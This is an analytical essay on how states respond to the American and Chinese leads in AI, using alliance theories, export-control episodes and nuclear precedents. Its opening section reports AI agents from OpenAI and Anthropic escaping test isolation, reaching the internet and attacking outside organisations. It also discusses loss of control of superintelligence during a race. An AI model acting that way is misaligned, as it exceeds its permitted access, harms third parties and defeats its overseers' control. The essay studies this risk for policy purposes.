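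Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but its staff made decisions that allowed it, and the company could have reduced the risk. A team there had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

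The damage was small. The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI eventually noticed and stopped them. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days while they attack an outsider, though it is weak evidence that an AI system could escape for good. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

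Other governments know about these cases because the companies published them. They would learn much less from a laboratory that kept quiet, in China or anywhere else. Anyone who judges recklessness by counting known incidents will therefore tend to overrate the danger from the more open country.

### Would a race endanger everyone?

The usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They don't try to show that either is true.

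A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if the owner lost control of it. An advantage that large would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Rivals who understood the stakes might attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy.

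Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI as three dangers of racing. They stress that an AI system could do great harm without being hostile. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill lies where engineers want to build a reservoir. The engineers flood the anthill even though they don't hate ants. In a race, developers would have less time and money for safety research, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking their work. An uncontrolled system would endanger the leading state's allies as much as its rivals.

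The weakest premise in these arguments is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, since nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack. If that premise is false, a single escaped system is much less likely to overpower everyone, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the risk would be lower. Smaller accidents can happen without a decisive advantage, as they did with OpenAI's agents.

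Another premise is that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state will hold back if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each state does better by racing whatever the other does. When read to match the paper's text, its payoff table gives a state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 1 + *p* for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

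The answer depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which the paper sets very low because it expects a lone racer to face war or lose control. The table keeps the other payoffs the same:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No confidence is enough |

A government that thinks it could win safely belongs in one of the bottom rows, and one that expects a disaster belongs in the top row. So whether restraint is possible depends largely on how dangerous officials think the technology is.

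In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington regards a Chinese lead as no better than losing control, it will build unless its estimate of the chance that China will build falls below 10%. If it thought the risk of losing control was only 1%, it would have to be 99% sure that China wouldn't build before it held back. So the less officials worry about accidents, the harder it would be to reassure them about their rivals.

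An ally of the racing state would judge the same gamble differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 50 to the leader and 10 to its ally, and that losing control of the AI costs each of them 100. The leader gains on average if the risk of losing control is below one in three, but the ally gains only if it is below one in eleven. At any risk in between, a well-meaning leader would keep racing while its ally would want it to stop.

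Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is a race to superintelligence yet. They see little sign that China is trying to win one, and cite research that attributes the idea of a race mostly to people in the American technology industry. They also note that Washington loosened some of its controls on chip exports, which a country in a desperate race would be unlikely to do. But Washington tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips abroad in November, so export policy is now mixed evidence. Governments' public statements are also a poor guide to secret projects.

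A close race may be riskier than a long lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the American government has shown little interest in using a lead that way. Other countries face a trade-off. A long lead makes the leader more powerful, and so more threatening on Walt's account, but it also gives the leader less reason to cut corners on safety.

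### How governments responded

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, announced in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in response to the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The office also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

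By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during testing. The Commission is treating the matter as a possible breach of European law by a company and has not accused the United States of anything.

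President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments that day, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, including Britain and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also signed. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, which is when the July break-in happened. The signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents, and the governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable when harm crosses borders.

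Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call, so the states with the strongest models made no promises. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak. For example, developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate". Nothing in the text is aimed at the United States, and several signatories are American allies that were trying to bind American companies to common rules without Washington's signature.

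On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he kept chip controls out of the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid and constructive. Within a week Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to the alert channel and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen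 after an alert.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have spent those four days assuming that the American government had ordered the attack. An alert channel could not have helped, because the Americans had nothing to report until they knew their own models were responsible.

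A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the operators. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike before his officers concluded that the rocket was harmless.

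### Bikini and Chernobyl

Two nuclear accidents are useful precedents, because one harmed the citizens of an ally and the other mostly worried rivals. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the zone the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 crewmen fell ill, and one died that September. About 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Japan still kept its alliance with the United States, which paid $2 million in compensation.

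Protests around the world helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Most other states joined them. Among other motives, the superpowers had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis the year before and wanted to make it harder for new countries to get the bomb. They also gave up little, because they could continue testing underground. France and China refused to join. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the French test site in protest. France moved its tests underground after 1974.

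The Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 became public because workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Moscow had not warned even its ally Poland, which gave iodine to about 18 million people. The Soviet Union's enemies did not respond by strengthening their alliance against it. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day.

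In both cases the careless state helped make the rules, and there are good reasons it usually should. Allies can combine their armies to deter an attack but not an accident. The careless state also suffers, as the Soviet Union did far more than anyone else after Chernobyl, so it has some reason to cooperate. Rivals may even help each other. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety techniques would be more awkward to share, because a model that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to the owner's army.

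New Zealand came closest to breaking with a friendly leading state over nuclear risk. In 1985 it refused to let an American destroyer visit because the ship might have been carrying nuclear weapons, and the United States suspended its promise to defend the country. New Zealanders worried about becoming a target in a war as well as about accidents, and their government did not look for another protector.

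The AI case may be harder than either precedent. The test ban let the superpowers continue dangerous activities where they wouldn't affect anyone else, and the AI equivalent would be testing dangerous models in isolation. OpenAI mistakenly thought it was doing that in July. Satellites can spot the large data centres that Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need, but they can't show whether the tests inside are properly isolated.

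Countries outside the leading pair could also object to rules that the leaders write for themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a governing council that initially has only two members, the United States and China. According to the draft, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. That is a good reason to include both countries, but Brazil or India might see this arrangement as a permanent privilege for two states they already consider too powerful.

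### Where recklessness fits in Walt's theory

One option is to treat recklessness as part of offensive capability, since the skill that lets a model break into a foreign hospital's network on command could also let it do so by accident. But offensive capability tends to grow with a state's lead, whereas recklessness depends on its safeguards, so a third-place country with careless laboratories could be more dangerous in this sense than a careful leader. Walt also defines offensive capability by what an attacker can do at an acceptable cost, and an accident has no attacker to weigh that cost.

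Another option is to add recklessness to the theory as a fifth factor. It couldn't be multiplied with the others, because a leading state with no hostile intent would still score zero however careless it was. A researcher would have to calculate the danger of an attack and the danger of an accident separately and add them together. The total would describe what a foreign government has to worry about fairly well, but it would predict alliances badly. It implies that states will ally against careless countries, and neither Japan in 1954 nor Western Europe in 1986 did so. A fifth factor would also give analysts one more way to make the theory fit any alliance after the fact.

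Recklessness is best treated as a separate problem that Walt's theory doesn't cover. Balancing against a careless leader could make things worse. Suppose each country that builds superintelligence runs an independent 10% risk of losing control of it. The overall risk is 10% with one builder, 19% with two, and about 27% if a worried coalition builds a third system. The coalition would be better protected from domination but more exposed to accidents.

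Recklessness can affect alliances by changing what other states believe about the leading state's intentions. If a government ignores warnings and hides its accidents, others may reasonably conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them. They may not care much whether that government is hostile or merely indifferent, and could then resist it as Walt's theory predicts.

Proof of good intentions wouldn't remove the danger of an accident. A state that leads in AI could keep its chips in a foreign country as a deposit or accept binding limits on the use of force, and its models could still escape from a test. To reassure other states about accidents, it would have to let them inspect how it isolates its models, how quickly it notices when they misbehave, and whether it can shut them down. It could safely publish most of this safety information, although publishing how capable its models are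 might alarm foreign intelligence services.

The next serious AI accident, particularly one that does real damage in an allied country, will be a useful test of whether allies treat the leading state's recklessness as a threat. If they ask for inspections and joint rules, they are treating the leader as careless. If they also start moving their hospitals and ministries off its systems, they will be protecting themselves from the leader, whatever they think of its motives.

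## How have states reacted to the American and Chinese leads?

Some governments were moving off American systems well before the Hugging Face break-in. In June 2025 Denmark's digital ministry announced that it would stop using Microsoft's office software, after President Trump had spent months refusing to rule out taking Greenland, a Danish territory, by force. Office software isn't frontier AI, but Denmark had been one of America's most loyal allies, and the United States was no more powerful that June than a year earlier. It had changed how it treated its allies, which makes 2025 and 2026 a useful first test of whether governments respond to power or to threat.

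### What each theory predicts

The newest of these theories dates from 2008, so nobody shaped them to fit the last two years. But anyone applying them now knows roughly what happened, so it helps to state in advance what evidence would count against each one.

| Theory | Prediction for 2025 and 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Most states oppose the United States and lean towards China, the weaker leader | Rich, capable states stay with the United States |
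| Balance of threat (Walt) | China's neighbours stay close to Washington, and countries that Washington threatens pull away | Reactions don't vary with distance or conduct |
| Overwhelming power (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Hardly anyone resists the United States, even if it behaves badly | Allies pay to depend on it less |
| Shared ideology (Owen) | Democracies side with the United States, autocracies with China | Democracies pull away, or autocracies sign up |
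| Gain (Schweller) | States join whoever offers most, or take from both | States refuse good offers from a country they fear |

The United States has several times as much computing power for AI as China, so on Waltz's logic other states should at least be helping China to catch up. A defender of Waltz could object that China isn't clearly the weaker side overall, because its economy is already the larger one after adjusting for prices, but that doesn't change the balance in AI.

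### Walt on the predatory hegemon

Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, says that the United States under Trump tries to come out ahead in every deal, with friends as well as rivals. A predatory hegemon prefers a deal that leaves its partner worse off to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. During the Cold War, he writes, American leaders sometimes bullied their allies but wanted them to prosper, because prosperous allies helped contain the Soviet Union.

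Most of his examples are about money. In July 2025 Trump put a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. He also raised doubts about whether he would defend allies and used those doubts to extract trade concessions. A few are about territory. Danish military intelligence wrote in its December 2025 threat assessment that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. A fair test of Walt's theory needs this kind of evidence.

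Walt expects weaker states to tolerate such treatment if they depend heavily on the American market or fear another country more. He thinks many will appease Washington for now, because moving supply chains is slow and expensive, while they quietly look for other partners. He doesn't expect a "vast countervailing coalition", since the United States is "too strong and favorably positioned" to face one. In *The United States Has Become a Rogue State*, published that March, Walt (2026) turned to what the rest of the world could do about it.

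Walt's forecast has two weaknesses as a test of his theory. First, he explains the missing coalition partly by American strength, which is Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation, so the coalition's absence can't show that he is right and they are wrong. Only the efforts to reduce dependence can show that. Second, an unfair trade deal is very different from an invasion. His 1987 theory was about states' security, and counting such deals as threats would make the concept even more elastic than his critics feared. Greenland fits the original theory much better than the tariffs do.

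### Eighteen days in June

The best AI-specific evidence comes from June 2026. Around the start of the month, Anthropic announced that it would share Mythos, its strongest model, with governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) suggests that American allies may have been relieved. Anthropic also released Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public.

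Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

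Observers disagreed about Washington's purpose in issuing the order. Fortune (2026) suggested that the real target may have been Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company." AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggested that the government might have used export controls to keep Fable from everybody. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

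The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, was more critical. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The report also said that the American government's idea of digital sovereignty closely resembles China's, in which the state asserts control over its companies, and cited an executive order of 2 June asking American developers to give the government 30 days of early access to new models.

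European governments complained about US export controls on Anthropic, and then asked for access to the best models. On 14 June a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron led talks on access to the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*). A report carried by the Grenada Chronicle quotes him calling the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist".

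The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, after eighteen days. Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That wording is unlikely to reassure foreign customers. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

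Allied governments seem to have worried more about going without American AI than about what the United States might do to them with it. Walt's theory is mainly about the second fear. These governments did not publicly accuse Washington of planning to use Mythos against them, and they wanted more access to it. Their behavior is better described as bargaining by dependent customers than as balancing.

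The French and Dutch reactions also count against explanations based on ideology. Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, right-wing nationalists who have much in common with Trump, joined the calls for Europe to have its own AI. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate from Macron's party, did too, and compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Nationalists can be expected to favour national technology anyway, but sharing Trump's politics evidently didn't make Bardella and Wilders trust his control of AI.

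The shutdown also did Europe little harm, so it doesn't show how governments would have reacted if it had stopped hospitals from working. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still on sale, that open models were only months behind, and that European ministries had not yet built American models deeply into their work. Governments therefore risked little by complaining and had no urgent reason to pay for an alternative.

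### The November chip rule

The American government both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Chinese companies could therefore apply to buy H200s during the part of June when French companies couldn't use Fable.

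On 16 November the bureau instead moved to restrict China's access to AI chips. Trump was leaving that day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often takes punitive technology measures before such meetings. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main requirements.

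The first concerns Chinese companies that had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, a practice the older export rules did not clearly forbid. Anyone supplying such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold works out at about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

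The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might pass them on to China. American-owned companies are largely exempt, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. Whatever its purpose, the exemption will tend to make the five countries more dependent on American firms.

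Southeast Asian governments cooperated with American efforts to keep chips from China. Singapore said it did not condone companies using its name to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia was already checking whether imported chips had been re-exported. Earlier in the year, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials had raided the local office of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, and found empty server racks. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

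None of this is balancing. These governments accommodated the country that had just restricted them, which is close to bandwagoning, but they did so to keep buying chips and not, as that term implies, because they feared an American attack.

Friendly governments can also complain, which is easier than balancing and sometimes works. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for buying chips. Poland was not in the top tier, though it spent a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member. Industry and allies protested. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it.

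### China builds its own capacity and a bloc

China is the clearest case of balancing, though not everything it does counts. Chinese companies often buy Huawei's chips because Washington won't let them buy better ones, which isn't balancing. Refusing better chips does count, and in September 2025, according to press reports, the Chinese internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made specially for the Chinese market. The government was accepting worse systems, or fewer of them, to depend less on the United States, which meets the test proposed earlier for separating balancing from ordinary industrial policy.

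But like China's naval build-up, this doesn't help to choose between Waltz and Walt, who would both expect it.

China has also organised other countries. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China inspired and which has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that China has to court third countries because it is trying to build an alternative coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies. This may explain why China, one of the two countries that own most AI, declared through its embassy in Washington that "AI should not be owned by major countries".

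China's founding of the organisation is a mild form of external balancing. Joining it shows much less about a member's motives, because members hope for a say in AI standards and can sign the charter without giving up American chips. Pakistan, a founding member, has also been offering the United States access to its critical minerals, according to Walt.

Pax Silica is harder to reconcile with balance-of-power theory, which predicts that states will join the weaker side. The group is led by the United States, the strongest AI power, and implicitly targets China, its main rival. Balance-of-threat theory can explain why states like Japan and India joined, because China is the nearer threat to them.

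### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he signed up in Shanghai as a founder of the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan is getting something from each side. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

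The former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging." Japan isn't, but Kazakhstan is, for reasons that are partly commercial and partly defensive. It lies between Russia and China, and it can use American investment to avoid depending on either. Its apparent neutrality between the two AI leaders could therefore also be cautious balancing against two powerful neighbours. We would have to know what Kazakh officials say in private to tell which motive matters more.

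Hedging works only while both blocs allow it. The State Department has warned that a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in a competing project. If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan will have to choose, and its choice will be much better evidence of its alignment than its two signatures. Walt's theory doesn't easily predict that choice, because China's proximity makes it threatening but also helps it punish Kazakhstan for leaving.

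### Middle powers talk about pooling

Countries that can't lead in AI have mostly been discussing what to do. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some choice over technology. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, saw similar thinking behind Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe in September.

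Cost is a serious obstacle to a joint effort by governments. According to AI Frontiers, Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. If ten governments each contributed $5 billion a year, they would have 40% of Meta's budget and would still have to agree on where to build the data centre.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues therefore favour chokepoints, meaning parts of the supply chain that the leaders can't easily replace. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The researchers think chokepoints are useful in almost any future, and most useful if AI advances quickly and the best systems become much better than cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the most reason to restrict access.

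A chokepoint protects a country from the AI leader only if its government is willing to use it against that leader. The Dutch government has so far used its control over ASML's machines mainly to restrict sales to China, at Washington's urging. Using it against the United States would be difficult, because the machines contain American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

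Most of these plans are still industrial policy by the test applied to China's chips. A few European offices have given up American word processors to depend less on the United States, but giving up American frontier AI for that reason is much rarer. According to Winter-Levy and his colleagues, many middle powers haven't yet made serious moves of any kind.

### States that tie themselves to American systems

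Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit explains the United Arab Emirates' turn to American chips better than fear does. The country gets an industry it could not have built alone. Walt adds that it secured special access to the chips around the time influential Emiratis and others were buying billions of dollars of tokens from the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. But an American stake in the country may also help protect it from Iran, which lies just across the Gulf. If that is the main motive, the Emirates are balancing against Iran.

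Japan and South Korea have a different reason. In 2025 both promised large investments in the United States in return for lower tariffs, which looks like paying tribute. But both are close to China and North Korea and host American troops, and they are appeasing the United States in trade so they can keep balancing against their neighbours. They also held trade talks with China in March 2025, the first between the three countries in five years, so neither is relying on American goodwill alone.

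### Predictions and record

The six countries below differ in their distance from each leader and in how Washington has treated them. The third column gives what Walt's theory would predict.

| Country | Most reason to fear | Expected | What it did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China | Stay with Washington despite tariffs | Paid to keep the relationship | Good |
| India | China | Stay fairly close to Washington | Sent its prime minister to China after a 50% American tariff, then joined Pax Silica in February 2026 | Fair |
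| Vietnam | China | Lean towards Washington | Expanded military ties with Russia | Poor |
| Canada | United States | Pull away | Set a goal of doubling exports to other countries within a decade and repaired relations with Beijing | Good |
| Denmark | United States over Greenland, Russia elsewhere | Resist over Greenland but stay in NATO | Did both | Good |
| Emirates | Iran | Side with Washington | Tied its AI industry to American chips | Good |

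Balance-of-power theory explains the six states' reactions least well. The United States is the strongest state and has the strongest AI, yet five of the six remain close American partners in at least some important respect. Ideology explains the reactions only a little better, and Canada and the Emirates are again the exceptions.

Brooks and Wohlforth's theory is harder to reject, because no states have formed an alliance against the United States. The nearest thing to one came in January 2026, when several European governments sent a few dozen soldiers to Greenland for a Danish-led exercise. Trump threatened those governments with tariffs and then backed down. The soldiers couldn't have stopped an American landing, but the governments that sent them were NATO allies, and it is hard to imagine them doing so two years earlier. American power had hardly changed in the meantime, so the episode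 is probably the best single piece of evidence for Walt's theory, although it had nothing to do with AI.

The pattern is weaker for AI itself. Canada is the country where Walt's theory most clearly predicts a move away from the United States, and its trade policy fits that prediction. Yet in June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, Canada reportedly agreed with a call for an American-led AI coalition. Canada can sell its oil and wheat to Asia or Europe, but the main alternative to American frontier AI is Chinese. A government without a good alternative may side with a state it fears, so Canada's agreement is weak evidence of how threatened it feels by the United States.

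Vietnam shares a border and has a sea dispute with China, so it ought to value American help. But Walt quotes an analyst who says that Trump's unpredictability has made the Vietnamese very sceptical about dealing with the United States. This supports the view that conduct matters, but the theory doesn't explain why American conduct outweighed China's proximity in Vietnam and not in Japan. Japan may have reacted differently because it has a defence treaty with the United States to lose.

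### Why two years is a weak test

Tariffs, Greenland and war in the Middle East all affected what governments thought of the United States during these two years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI. The June episode isolates it best, because one order changed access to AI overnight and another restored it eighteen days later. Governments had time to make speeches in that period, but not to replace a supplier.

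Few of the agreements are military. Neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization requires its members to fight for each other, so a country can join both, as Kazakhstan did. Counting their members as if they belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact would exaggerate how far the world has divided.

The scores in the table also depend on our judgements about whom each government fears, which we made already knowing the outcome. India could have scored "good" or "poor" depending on how much weight we gave to a summit photograph. Only the Danish entry rests on an intelligence report from before the country's main response. Other governments' reports from these years will mostly stay secret for decades.

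Coalitions are also slow. AI Frontiers suggests that middle powers could pool their purchases of AI, as four European countries did with the Eurofighter. That programme began in the 1980s, and the aircraft entered service in 2003. If governments did decide in June 2026 that they could no longer rely on American models, very little of their response would be visible by December.
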